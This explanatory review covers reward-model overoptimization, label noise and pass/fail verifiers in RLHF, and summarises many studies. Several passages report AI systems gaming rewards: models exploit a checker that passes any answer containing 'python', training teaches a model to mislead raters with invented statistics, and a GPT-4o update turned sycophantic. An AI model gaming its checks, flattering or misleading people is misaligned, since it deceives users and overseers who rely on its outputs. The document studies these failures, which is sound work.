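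Combining the five proxies recovered some of the lost quality. At N = 12,500, answers chosen by the combined score had gold scores up to about 30% higher than those chosen by a single proxy when labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. All five proxies had learned from the same labels, so this improvement must come from canceling errors that differed between them. The gap between 30% and 75% probably exaggerates how much more combining helps with noisy labels. In direct comparisons, answers chosen by the best combinations beat those chosen by single proxies about 57% of the time with correct labels and 58% with noisy ones. The percentage gain in gold score was probably larger with noisy labels because single proxies achieved less there, so a similar improvement was larger in proportion.

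Simply averaging the five scores didn't prevent overoptimization with noisy labels. Using the lowest score prevented it, and so did subtracting a penalty when the proxies disagreed. Coste and colleagues saw the same benefits in a run with 35% of labels reversed.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 billion to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M from 600 to 300,000, and tested best-of-N up to N = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any N.

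That peak height closely followed a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). For the smallest proxy with correct labels, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. Using log M instead explained 99.0%, too small a difference to favor either formula. For the two larger proxies, √(log M) fit better by a small but statistically significant margin.

The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes from the first 10,000 or so. However, Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, with 300 comparisons for each. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to more varied prompts instead of more comparisons.

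They derived the formula from a simplified model in which the quality of possible responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the optimized model may move at most K nats from the starting model, they prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The bound combines two limits.

1. A model that moves K nats can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations, even if its scores are perfect.
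2. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response. The developer can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, which is at most about √(2 × log(2pM)) standard deviations above average.

Once the KL budget K exceeds roughly log(pM), the second limit applies, and increasing K further can't raise that limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify 2.3 more nats. For best-of-N, whose KL divergence is about log N − 1, that means ten times as many draws. The rule doesn't give the right number of draws to start from, because p is an abstraction that nobody has measured.

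The evidence for this rule is weaker than for the formula for peak height, because the published fits concern how high the peak is, not the N at which it occurs. The simplified model also doesn't explain why quality falls. It assumes an ideal proxy that scores each response at its expected quality given the labels, and optimizing harder against such a proxy never lowers expected quality. Beyond log(pM), quality would only level off, so any fall must come from how real proxies differ from the ideal one.

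The two sets of results are compatible. In Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N, the peak's height is a × d/2, with d measured at the peak. If more comparisons lower b but don't change a, and the KL divergence at the peak grows with log M, then the peak's height grows with √(log M).

### The same law with a third of the labels wrong

Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so labels were often wrong for close pairs but rarely for clear ones. Overall, 33.6% of the labels were wrong. Two sets of such labels would agree about 58% of the time under the normal model used earlier for human raters, less often than Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did.

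The √(log M) formula still fitted well, explaining 95.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy and 96.3% for the middle one. It also held when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-N with a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. In their theory, the upper bound on the gain is the same with noisy labels as with correct ones. Noise lowers the gain guaranteed from a limited number of comparisons, but the loss becomes negligible as M grows, because comparing each response with many others averages out the errors.

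A good fit shows that peak height grows in the same way when labels are noisy, but noise could still lower every peak. If errors were spread evenly, 300,000 labels that are wrong 33.6% of the time would be roughly as useful as 32,000 correct ones. By the fitted formula, the peak would then lose about a third of the improvement that correct labels bring as M rises from 600 to 300,000. The real loss is probably smaller, because errors matter less on pairs where the two responses are almost equally good.

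In this account, unreliable labels act like a smaller dataset. Because √(log M) grows slowly, a developer who already has many comparisons gains little from cleaner labels or additional ones.

### Training without a reward model

Developers can also train a chatbot directly on preference labels. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the chatbot to favor the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the starting model did. DPO can still lead to overoptimization, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit.

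In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the allowed KL divergence grew, the models' win rate rose and then fell. Within a single training run, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data.

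Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in d, which they had used for best-of-N, fitted about as well. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest hardly did so with IPO. Among models of the same size, accuracy on the preference labels had no visible relation to the win rate, so a developer could not have found the peak by monitoring accuracy.

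Rafailov and colleagues use a small example to explain how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset contains two labels that rank the first two in opposite orders. DPO's training loss depends only on how the probabilities of these two responses change relative to each other. A model that gives each of them 50% fits the labels as well as possible, but so does a model that puts nearly all its probability on the third response, which no one has judged. The problem can also occur without noise. In a toy experiment with a single preference label, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

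### Noise from a random number generator

None of these experiments varied the reliability of human raters. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. used a model as the rater, and Coste et al. randomly reversed some of the model's labels. Rafailov et al. used human labels but didn't compare more reliable raters with less reliable ones.

Duan and colleagues describe reversing a fixed share of randomly chosen labels as a standard way to simulate noisy, subjective or contradictory judgments. Random reversals imitate careless clicking well enough, but they don't reproduce the greater disagreement that Pan and colleagues note on complex or ambiguous prompts. The Bradley-Terry labels of Aouad and colleagues are more realistic in that their errors fall mostly on close pairs. But those errors are still independent, so they don't represent a bias that most raters share.

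A direct test would have several groups of people label the same pairs, measure how well the members of each group agree with each other, and train a separate proxy on each group's labels. Different people would then have to judge the answers each proxy selects. This would take a great many people, and Gao and colleagues used a gold model because human labels were too expensive.

Lambert describes a cheaper design that Anthropic used with human labels. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized a chatbot against one, and scored the results with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data, but not a bias present in both halves, because both reward models would have learned it.

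## Is there a sharp threshold when the reward is pass or fail?

For some tasks, a checker program can replace the reward model. It runs the chatbot's code against unit tests, or compares the final answer to a math problem with an answer key, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In theory, reinforcement learning on such rewards has a sharp threshold: training raises accuracy if the checker is more likely to pass a correct answer than a wrong one, and lowers it if the reverse is true. Experiments mostly support this when the checker's errors are random. When a model can learn to trigger the errors, accuracy can collapse even if the checker looks nearly perfect at the start.

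### One number for two kinds of error

A checker's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that pass, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. The difference between them is known as Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has a J of 1, and one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0. J is negative if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones.

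In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) collected error rates from 58 studies. The first three rows below come from their survey, and the other two from *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

| Checker | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching by rules, math | 89.6% | 0% | 0.90 |
| A reward model used as a checker, math | 60.8% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
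| A language model as judge, math | 83.8% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| Public unit tests, code | up to 100% | 9% to 18% | at most 0.91 |
| A language model checking its own answers, olympiad problems | near 100% | 87% to 91% | at most 0.13 |

Rule-based matching mostly errs by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2. Unit tests mostly make the opposite error of passing incorrect code, because a few tests can't catch every bug.

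### Why the sign of J decides

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold for group relative policy optimization, a common training method. In this method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable.

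Let p be the probability that the model answers a question wrongly.

1. Correct answers earn TPR on average and wrong answers earn FPR, so the gap between them is J.
2. Subtracting the group's average leaves that gap unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, makes it J/σ.
3. The gap has little effect when p is near 0 or 1. Few groups then contain both correct and wrong answers to compare, and a given adjustment to the model also changes the probabilities less. Each effect contributes a factor of p(1 − p).

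With η for the learning rate, the result is

rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so p falls toward 0 when J is positive and rises until every answer is wrong when J is negative. If J is zero, p only drifts by chance. Noise that leaves J above zero slows training but doesn't change where it ends.

Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps, but this holds only early in training. Suppose a checker misjudges 25% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.5. By the equation, cutting wrong answers from 80% to 20% takes 2.1 times as long as with a perfect checker, but cutting them from 80% to 1% takes 4.5 times as long. Once mistakes are rare, a perfect checker gives nearly identical rewards, and dividing by their small standard deviation amplifies the few differences that remain.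 A noisy checker's rewards keep varying, so training with it loses this amplification.

The derivation assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, that training proceeds in small steps, and that the model sometimes answers correctly before training. It also leaves out a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With such a penalty, p settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J moves that point closer to the starting model. Noise then changes where training ends, and the outcome changes gradually with J instead of switching at a sharp threshold.

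### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, to write Python programs, and randomly changed some of the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After 1,410 steps it solved:

| J | Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs that fail | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
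| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. The noisy runs with a positive J were still well behind when training stopped, so the experiment doesn't show that all runs with a positive J end in the same place. False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. The equation predicts this for early training, when about 87% of programs are wrong. Random false positives then make σ about 0.44, compared with 0.19 for false negatives, and a larger σ means slower learning.

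Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and scored it by the average share of unit tests its programs passed on 90 other problems. They added noise by reversing, with some probability, all the test results for a group of answers. Late in training, the score was within one percentage point of the score from noise-free training at noise rates up to 20%, and two points lower at 30%. The best score was 8 points lower at 40% noise and 30 points lower at 50%.

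Reversing a whole group's results is a mild kind of noise. It exactly reverses every advantage in that group, so at a noise rate of 20%, four groups push the model in the right direction for each one that pushes it the wrong way. Reversing the results of individual answers scrambles the ranking within each group. At a 10% noise rate, the best score fell from 0.900 without noise to 0.891 when whole groups were reversed and 0.864 when individual results were reversed.

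Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, in a grid of 25 combinations with about one run each. Here are the best scores for nine of them:

| | 5% false positives | 30% false positives | 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false negatives | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% false negatives | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% false negatives | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

Scores barely change until both error rates are high. Even in the bottom right corner, where J is zero, the model improved on its starting score of 0.487. A separate penalty for leaving out a code block had no noise, so the model could still learn the format. The grid can't show whether false positives are worse than false negatives. Because the errors applied to whole groups, swapping the two rates produces essentially the same training signal, and differences such as 0.878 against 0.896 are probably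 due to chance.

Some models tolerate much less random noise than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for a share of math questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% accuracy with 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, even though J is 0.4 at that level and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### Wrong answer keys

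Zhu and Kang (2026) were much more pessimistic in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, where they found no safe level of noise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter math model with answer keys that contained the model's own mistakes. Earlier work had reported good results with keys that were supposedly all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of those keys were correct and removed them. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong keys rose, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%.

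The theory can explain the steady fall if J is calculated separately for each question. When a question's answer key is wrong, correct answers always fail and wrong answers that match the key pass, so J is negative on that question. If 10% of keys are wrong, J averaged over all questions is still above 0.8, but training on a tenth of the questions pushes the model towards mistakes. J stays positive on every question when errors are drawn afresh for each group, as in the experiments by Plesner and colleagues.

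The two results may not conflict at low noise levels. The 95% interval that Plesner and colleagues report at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so it doesn't rule out a loss like the one Zhu and Kang report.

Even when every answer key was wrong, the model did better with one attempt per question after training than before. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, which suggests that it had learned the format and little mathematics.

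Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human errors. They checked a sample of 600 questions that ask for database queries, found mistakes in 62% of them, and corrected those mistakes. Across five models, training on the corrected version gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the original.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of several decimal numbers and built particular errors into the checker. Qwen3-1.7B started at 20.6% accuracy and OLMo3-7B at 16.2%.

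| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Passes any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

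The last row does not fit a simple reading of the threshold. That checker passed every correct answer, so its TPR was 1 and J could not fall below zero. J was close to 1 before training because few responses contained "python". But any response containing the word earned the full reward, while an ordinary attempt earned it only about a fifth of the time. The models learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up result.

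"Certainly" did less harm because the models could add it to a genuine attempt. Once nearly every response contained the word, all answers in a group earned the same reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from. When "python" produced a false pass only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it, presumably because correct arithmetic soon earned more reward.

AI judges can have these weaknesses. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the judge's rewards kept rising, which looks like overoptimization. Each result comes from a single run.

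A model can't always exploit a repeatable error. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 problems, either with their original tests, about three per problem, or with about a hundred extra tests per problem instead. The original tests pass the same wrong programs every time. After 400 steps, the model trained on the original tests had earned 8.4 points more reward than the one trained on the extra tests, but its accuracy on held-out problems was 0.2 points lower. The upper confidence limit for the accuracy gap was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point margin Zhang set in advance.

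The wrong programs that passed were mostly specific to one problem, whereas "python" worked on every sum. The model already wrote wrong programs that passed before training, and their share of the rewards didn't grow. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either.

Longer training might have changed the result. Gupta and Joshi list one run in which a model began to exploit a logic checker at about step 250, and another in which an AI judge's rewards diverged from true accuracy near step 450. Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no increase in false positives, though for one of them the test could easily have missed a modest increase. Larger models may also find exploits that these small models could not.

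### Why resampling hits a ceiling

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and draw answers until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false positives then cap accuracy, however many answers the developer draws. If a share a of answers is correct,

accuracy among passes = a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR)

Suppose 20% of answers are correct, 95% of correct answers pass, and 10% of wrong answers pass. Then 19% of all answers are correct and pass, and 8% are wrong and pass, so about 70% of passing answers (19/27) are correct.

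| Draws allowed | Nothing passes | Returns a correct answer | Returns a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| 4 | 28% | 50% | 21% |
| 10 | 4% | 67% | 28% |
| No limit | 0% | 70% | 30% |

More draws raise the chance that at least one answer passes, but not the chance that a passing answer is correct. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first try would be more accurate than this one, however many draws this one gets.

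The checker's J is 0.85, so training against it could in theory bring accuracy close to 100%. Training can exceed the ceiling because it changes the model. Each pass through the checker multiplies the odds of a correct answer by TPR/FPR, which is 9.5 here. If the developer retrained the model to reproduce its passing answers, about 70% of its new answers would be correct. Among the new answers that passed the checker, 96% would be correct. This works only if the checker's error rates stay the same.

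In the example, extra draws on a single question are always worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 19/8 (about 2.4) times the value of a correct one, and never worthwhile if it is more. Real sets of questions vary in difficulty. Easy questions tend to get a passing answer early, so those left after many draws are hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. On a set of programming problems, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of draws was often below 10 when wrong programs were penalized, even if there was no penalty for drawing.

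### What carries over to preference labels

A preference label is also a verdict on whether the first response is better than the second. If a share e of labels is wrong, TPR is 1 − e and FPR is e, so J is 1 − 2e, the same factor by which flipped labels shrink the signal. Labels therefore pass the threshold when they are right more than half the time.

If all comparisons are equally hard, the reliability of a single label is 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, and this equals J². Agreement of 63% gives a J of 0.51, and 56% gives 0.35, so published human labels are well above the threshold. But because J is squared, we can't tell from agreement whether it is positive or negative. For example, two raters who are each right 25% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 75% of the time.

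The claim that noise affects only the speed of learning doesn't carry over to reward models. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so random mistakes in its training labels become repeatable errors in its scores, which a chatbot may learn to exploit. Pass/fail rewards also stop driving further change once every answer passes, while a reward model's scores can keep rising. And because pass/fail rewards are always 0 or 1, they can't contain the enormous errors that heavy tails produce.

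As with answer keys, preference labels can be above the threshold on average but below it in some cases. Labels that are right 75% of the time overall might be right only 40% of the time when the worse response is longer. J is −0.2 on those pairs, so more labels of the same kind would not help.

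## Does a reliability estimate hold while the model is being optimized?

A reliability estimate usually does not hold during optimization, because a developer measures it on one model's answers and optimization then changes those answers. If the new answers are more alike in quality, reliability falls even though the raters are as careful as before. If they no longer resemble the answers that people labeled, the reward model's scores become less accurate. If they appeal to raters for the wrong reasons, raters may be wrong more often even though they agree with one another as much as before.

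### When answers become more alike

A bathroom scale that is off by a kilogram or so can rank a random group of adults by weight, but not boxers in the same weight class, because the boxers' weights differ less and the scale's errors are just as large. Psychologists call this problem restriction of range.

The same thing happens to preference labels. In the earlier example of raters who agree 73% of the time, halving the spread of quality cut their reliability from 0.66 to 0.33. This is because the variance due to real differences in quality falls to a quarter, from 66% of the original total to 16.5%, while the error variance stays at 34%.

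| Spread of quality, relative to the original | Reliability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.66 | 73% |
| 75% | 0.52 | 68% |
| 50% | 0.33 | 61% |
| 25% | 0.11 | 53% |

Best-of-N only partly narrows the spread in answer quality. If the reward model's scores also have a reliability of 0.66, then 34% of the variance in quality is unrelated to the scores, and selection doesn't reduce that part. The spread among best-of-64 winners would still be 69% of the spread among random answers, and raters comparing two winners would agree about 66% of the time. With perfect scores, the spread would fall to 45% and agreement to 59%. A more reliable signal therefore removes more of the differences that raters need to tell answers apart.

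This doesn't change the earlier formula for the gain from best-of-N, because all N answers come from the starting model. The loss appears when a developer trains the chatbot on the winning answers and begins another round. If the spread has halved and the reward model's errors are as large as before, best-of-16 gains about 0.51 original standard deviations, compared with 1.43 in the first round.

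Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023), on its chatbot of that name, gives the accuracy of two real reward models by how much better the rater thought the preferred response was:

| Rater's judgment | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

If a better chatbot turned most "significantly better" pairs into "slightly better" ones, the helpfulness model's accuracy would drop by about 20 points even if the model didn't change. Noisier labels would cause part of that drop, because Meta's raters also agreed less when the two responses were similar, and people seem less likely to repeat their own choice when their preference is slight.

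### Answers unlike the labeled ones

More labels on the starting model's answers may not help a reward model score the optimized model's answers. In a simple example, quality depends only on length and equals 6x − x², where x is the length in hundreds of words, so it peaks at 300 words. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed number of points per hundred words. If the starting model's answers range evenly from 0 to 200 words, the best fit adds 4 points per hundred. For answers of 200 to 400 words the best fit adds nothing, and for 300 to 500 words it subtracts 2. Even a million labels on the short answers would only make the estimate of 4 more precise.

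*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to reward models that can't represent people's preferences exactly. Such a model learns the best approximation for its training data, but that approximation stops being the best one as the chatbot changes. Even with unlimited labels, training may not reach the best possible chatbot. Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, so experiments are needed to measure how large the problem is.

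In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this for Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They trained five reward models on comparisons between Pythia's own answers, comparisons between other models' answers from the UltraFeedback dataset, or a mixture. They used a gold reward model both to label the comparisons and to judge the five models' accuracy.

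| Share of prompts with Pythia's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |

A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would have picked the reward model in the first row, which was the worst of the five on the answers it would score during training. Under the normal model, its accuracies correspond to a reliability of 0.54 on UltraFeedback and 0.07 on the training answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind did little to improve Pythia and tended to lower true quality.

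Unfamiliarity explains only part of the gap, because even the reward model trained entirely on Pythia's answers was right on just 66.0% of them. Answers from one small model probably differ less in quality than answers from many models, so restriction of range may contribute here too.

These figures describe Pythia before reinforcement learning. Accuracy could drop further as training proceeds, though it doesn't always. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward equal to an AI judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. It compared these estimates with an answer key for all 25,600 answers the model wrote during each training run. The estimates were off by about 7 percentage points on average, half as much as those of a comparison judge. The average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed about the same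 throughout. The questions had known answers, so the result may not carry over to matters of taste.

### When accuracy is not enough

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model orders answers, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, training does little to favor any of them. Razin and colleagues measure this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across a model's own answers to a prompt. They prove a lower limit on the time it takes to raise quality by a given amount, and this limit doubles when reward variance falls to an eighth of its original value.

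To test the idea, they compressed the gold model's scores without changing their order. This produced a reward model with 100% accuracy but a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained ones on the same scale. It raised true quality more slowly than less accurate models did. Even the uncompressed gold scores, with a variance of 0.26, did worse at first than one of the trained reward models. The trained model's advantage was temporary, because true quality levels off sooner and can fall when the reward model is imperfect. For best-of-N, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

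Reward variance should also shrink as training makes a model's answers more alike, so progress may slow even if the reward model still ranks those answers correctly.

Some errors can even speed training up, according to Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning, the push toward an answer equals its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Consider a model that writes three kinds of answer:

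| Answer | Reward | Probability | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1% | 0.016 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 20% | 0.284 |
| All others | −1 | 79% | −0.300 |

The push toward the mediocre answer is about 18 times as strong as the push toward the best one because the model already writes the mediocre answer more often. Training can then get stuck on it for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1 would prevent this.

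Shang and colleagues also show that errors usually do little harm if they concern answers the model rarely writes, or if the wrong score is still below the model's average. A reliability estimate doesn't distinguish these errors from harmful ones, so Shang and colleagues tried a version of accuracy that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking when the worse answer scores below the model's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this version usually predicted the gain in true quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

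### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result?

Training a chatbot with every available reward model is expensive, so developers would like to choose one by its benchmark accuracy. Three other studies tested whether this works.

- Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark that mostly asks a reward model to pick the one good response out of four. They used 113 reward models for best-of-16 and 17 for reinforcement learning.
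- Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each one took a turn as the gold model for the other nine.
- Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to choose training data for DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots' answers, then compared the resulting chatbots in 12,190 votes.

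| Study | Method | Reward models | Correlation between accuracy and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | Best-of-N | 10 | 0.75 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 0.64 |
| Frick and colleagues | DPO | 9 | 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 13 | Below 0.4 |
| Razin and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 6 | −0.28 on the model's own answers |

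Accuracy predicts best-of-N results well and reinforcement learning results less well. The negative figure in the last row is partly due to the compressed gold model, which was perfectly accurate by design but improved Pythia slowly.

Malik and colleagues found that a very low benchmark score predicted poor results in reinforcement learning, but that reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 gave similar results. The match between the reward model and the chatbot mattered more. If the two came from different base models, or had trained on different prompts, the chatbot did much worse, even with some of the top-scoring reward models. They recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model.

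The DPO result is encouraging but imprecise, because with only nine reward models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Four of the nine left the chatbot about as popular as before, and one developer's 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a better chatbot than its 20-billion-parameter one. Scores on the original RewardBench, the best-known benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the votes. All the training responses came from the starting model, so the reward models never scored responses from a chatbot that training had already changed. Frick and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may need different qualities in a reward model.

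Wen, Lou and colleagues found that testing reward models on the optimized model's own responses didn't consistently improve predictions, which seems to contradict Razin and colleagues. For best-of-N, the rank correlation was 0.64, compared with 0.75 on the benchmark's original responses. This is probably because their ten reward models differed only in how many labels were wrong, so changing the responses may have lowered the accuracy of all ten without changing which was best. Razin and colleagues' reward models had learned from different models' answers, so their ranking did change.

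The most useful test pairs also depended on the optimization method. Accuracy predicted the result best on pairs of a middling and a poor response for best-of-N, and on pairs of a top and a middling response for reinforcement learning, which optimized harder. Wen, Lou and colleagues also found that reward models with similar accuracy could lead to very different amounts of overoptimization. As N grew, true quality hardly fell with one gold model but fell for nearly every proxy with another.

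### Winning the raters over

Optimization might also make raters less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded answers using either a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes or a specialized one trained on people's judgments of similar answers, and they rewarded programs for passing two simple tests. Then 35 hired readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program.

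Training raised the raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the answers more correct. The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Its last column assumes that raters judge independently and that every wrong answer is equally likely to be approved.

| Task | Wrong answers approved, before and after | Implied agreement between two raters, before and after |
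|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7%, 70.2% | 50%, 58% |
| Questions, specialized reward model | 41.0%, 65.1% | 52%, 55% |
| Programs | 29.6%, 47.9% | 58%, 50% |

On the questions, raters would have agreed more often after training even though they were wrong more often. On the programs, agreement and accuracy would both have fallen. A developer who monitored only agreement could not have told whether raters were becoming more or less accurate. Some of the trained model's arguments cited invented statistics, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

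This evidence now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the code, including one that cut inputs short. A model that can't see the relevant part of a passage can still learn to be persuasive even though it can't learn to be right. Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the general reward model. With a newer language model and a more realistic setup, the misleading behavior disappeared, though the model learned little that was useful. Once they also fixed the bugs, training greatly improved true accuracy. They did not rerun the programming task, where the code had cut short about 35% of the prompts.

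The original experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary training on human feedback misleads people. It may show what happens when a model can't earn more reward by being right, which could also occur without a bug if the questions are too hard. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is a real case in which human ratings failed to reveal a fault. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined a reward based on users' clicks with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't measure how much each change contributed.

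Before the release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users and tracked their clicks, their choices between answers, and how much they used it. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI's standard tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

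The test users were rating the new model's own answers, so outdated labels can't explain why their ratings didn't reveal the problem. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The doubts of a few experts turned out to be more informative than the satisfaction of a larger number of users, although the doubts were vague and OpenAI had not asked the experts to look for sycophancy.

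### What fresh labels repair

Labels on the current model's answers can make a reward model more accurate on those answers. Meta collected new comparisons with each of five successive versions of its chatbot and retrained the reward model along the way. In the length example, labels on answers of 200 to 400 words would show that longer answers in that range are not better on average. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, using Pythia's own answers for half of the prompts raised accuracy on Pythia's answers from 58.7% to 64.0% and barely lowered it on other models' answers. Using Pythia's answers for all prompts added only two more points and lowered accuracy on other models' answers by almost 13 points.

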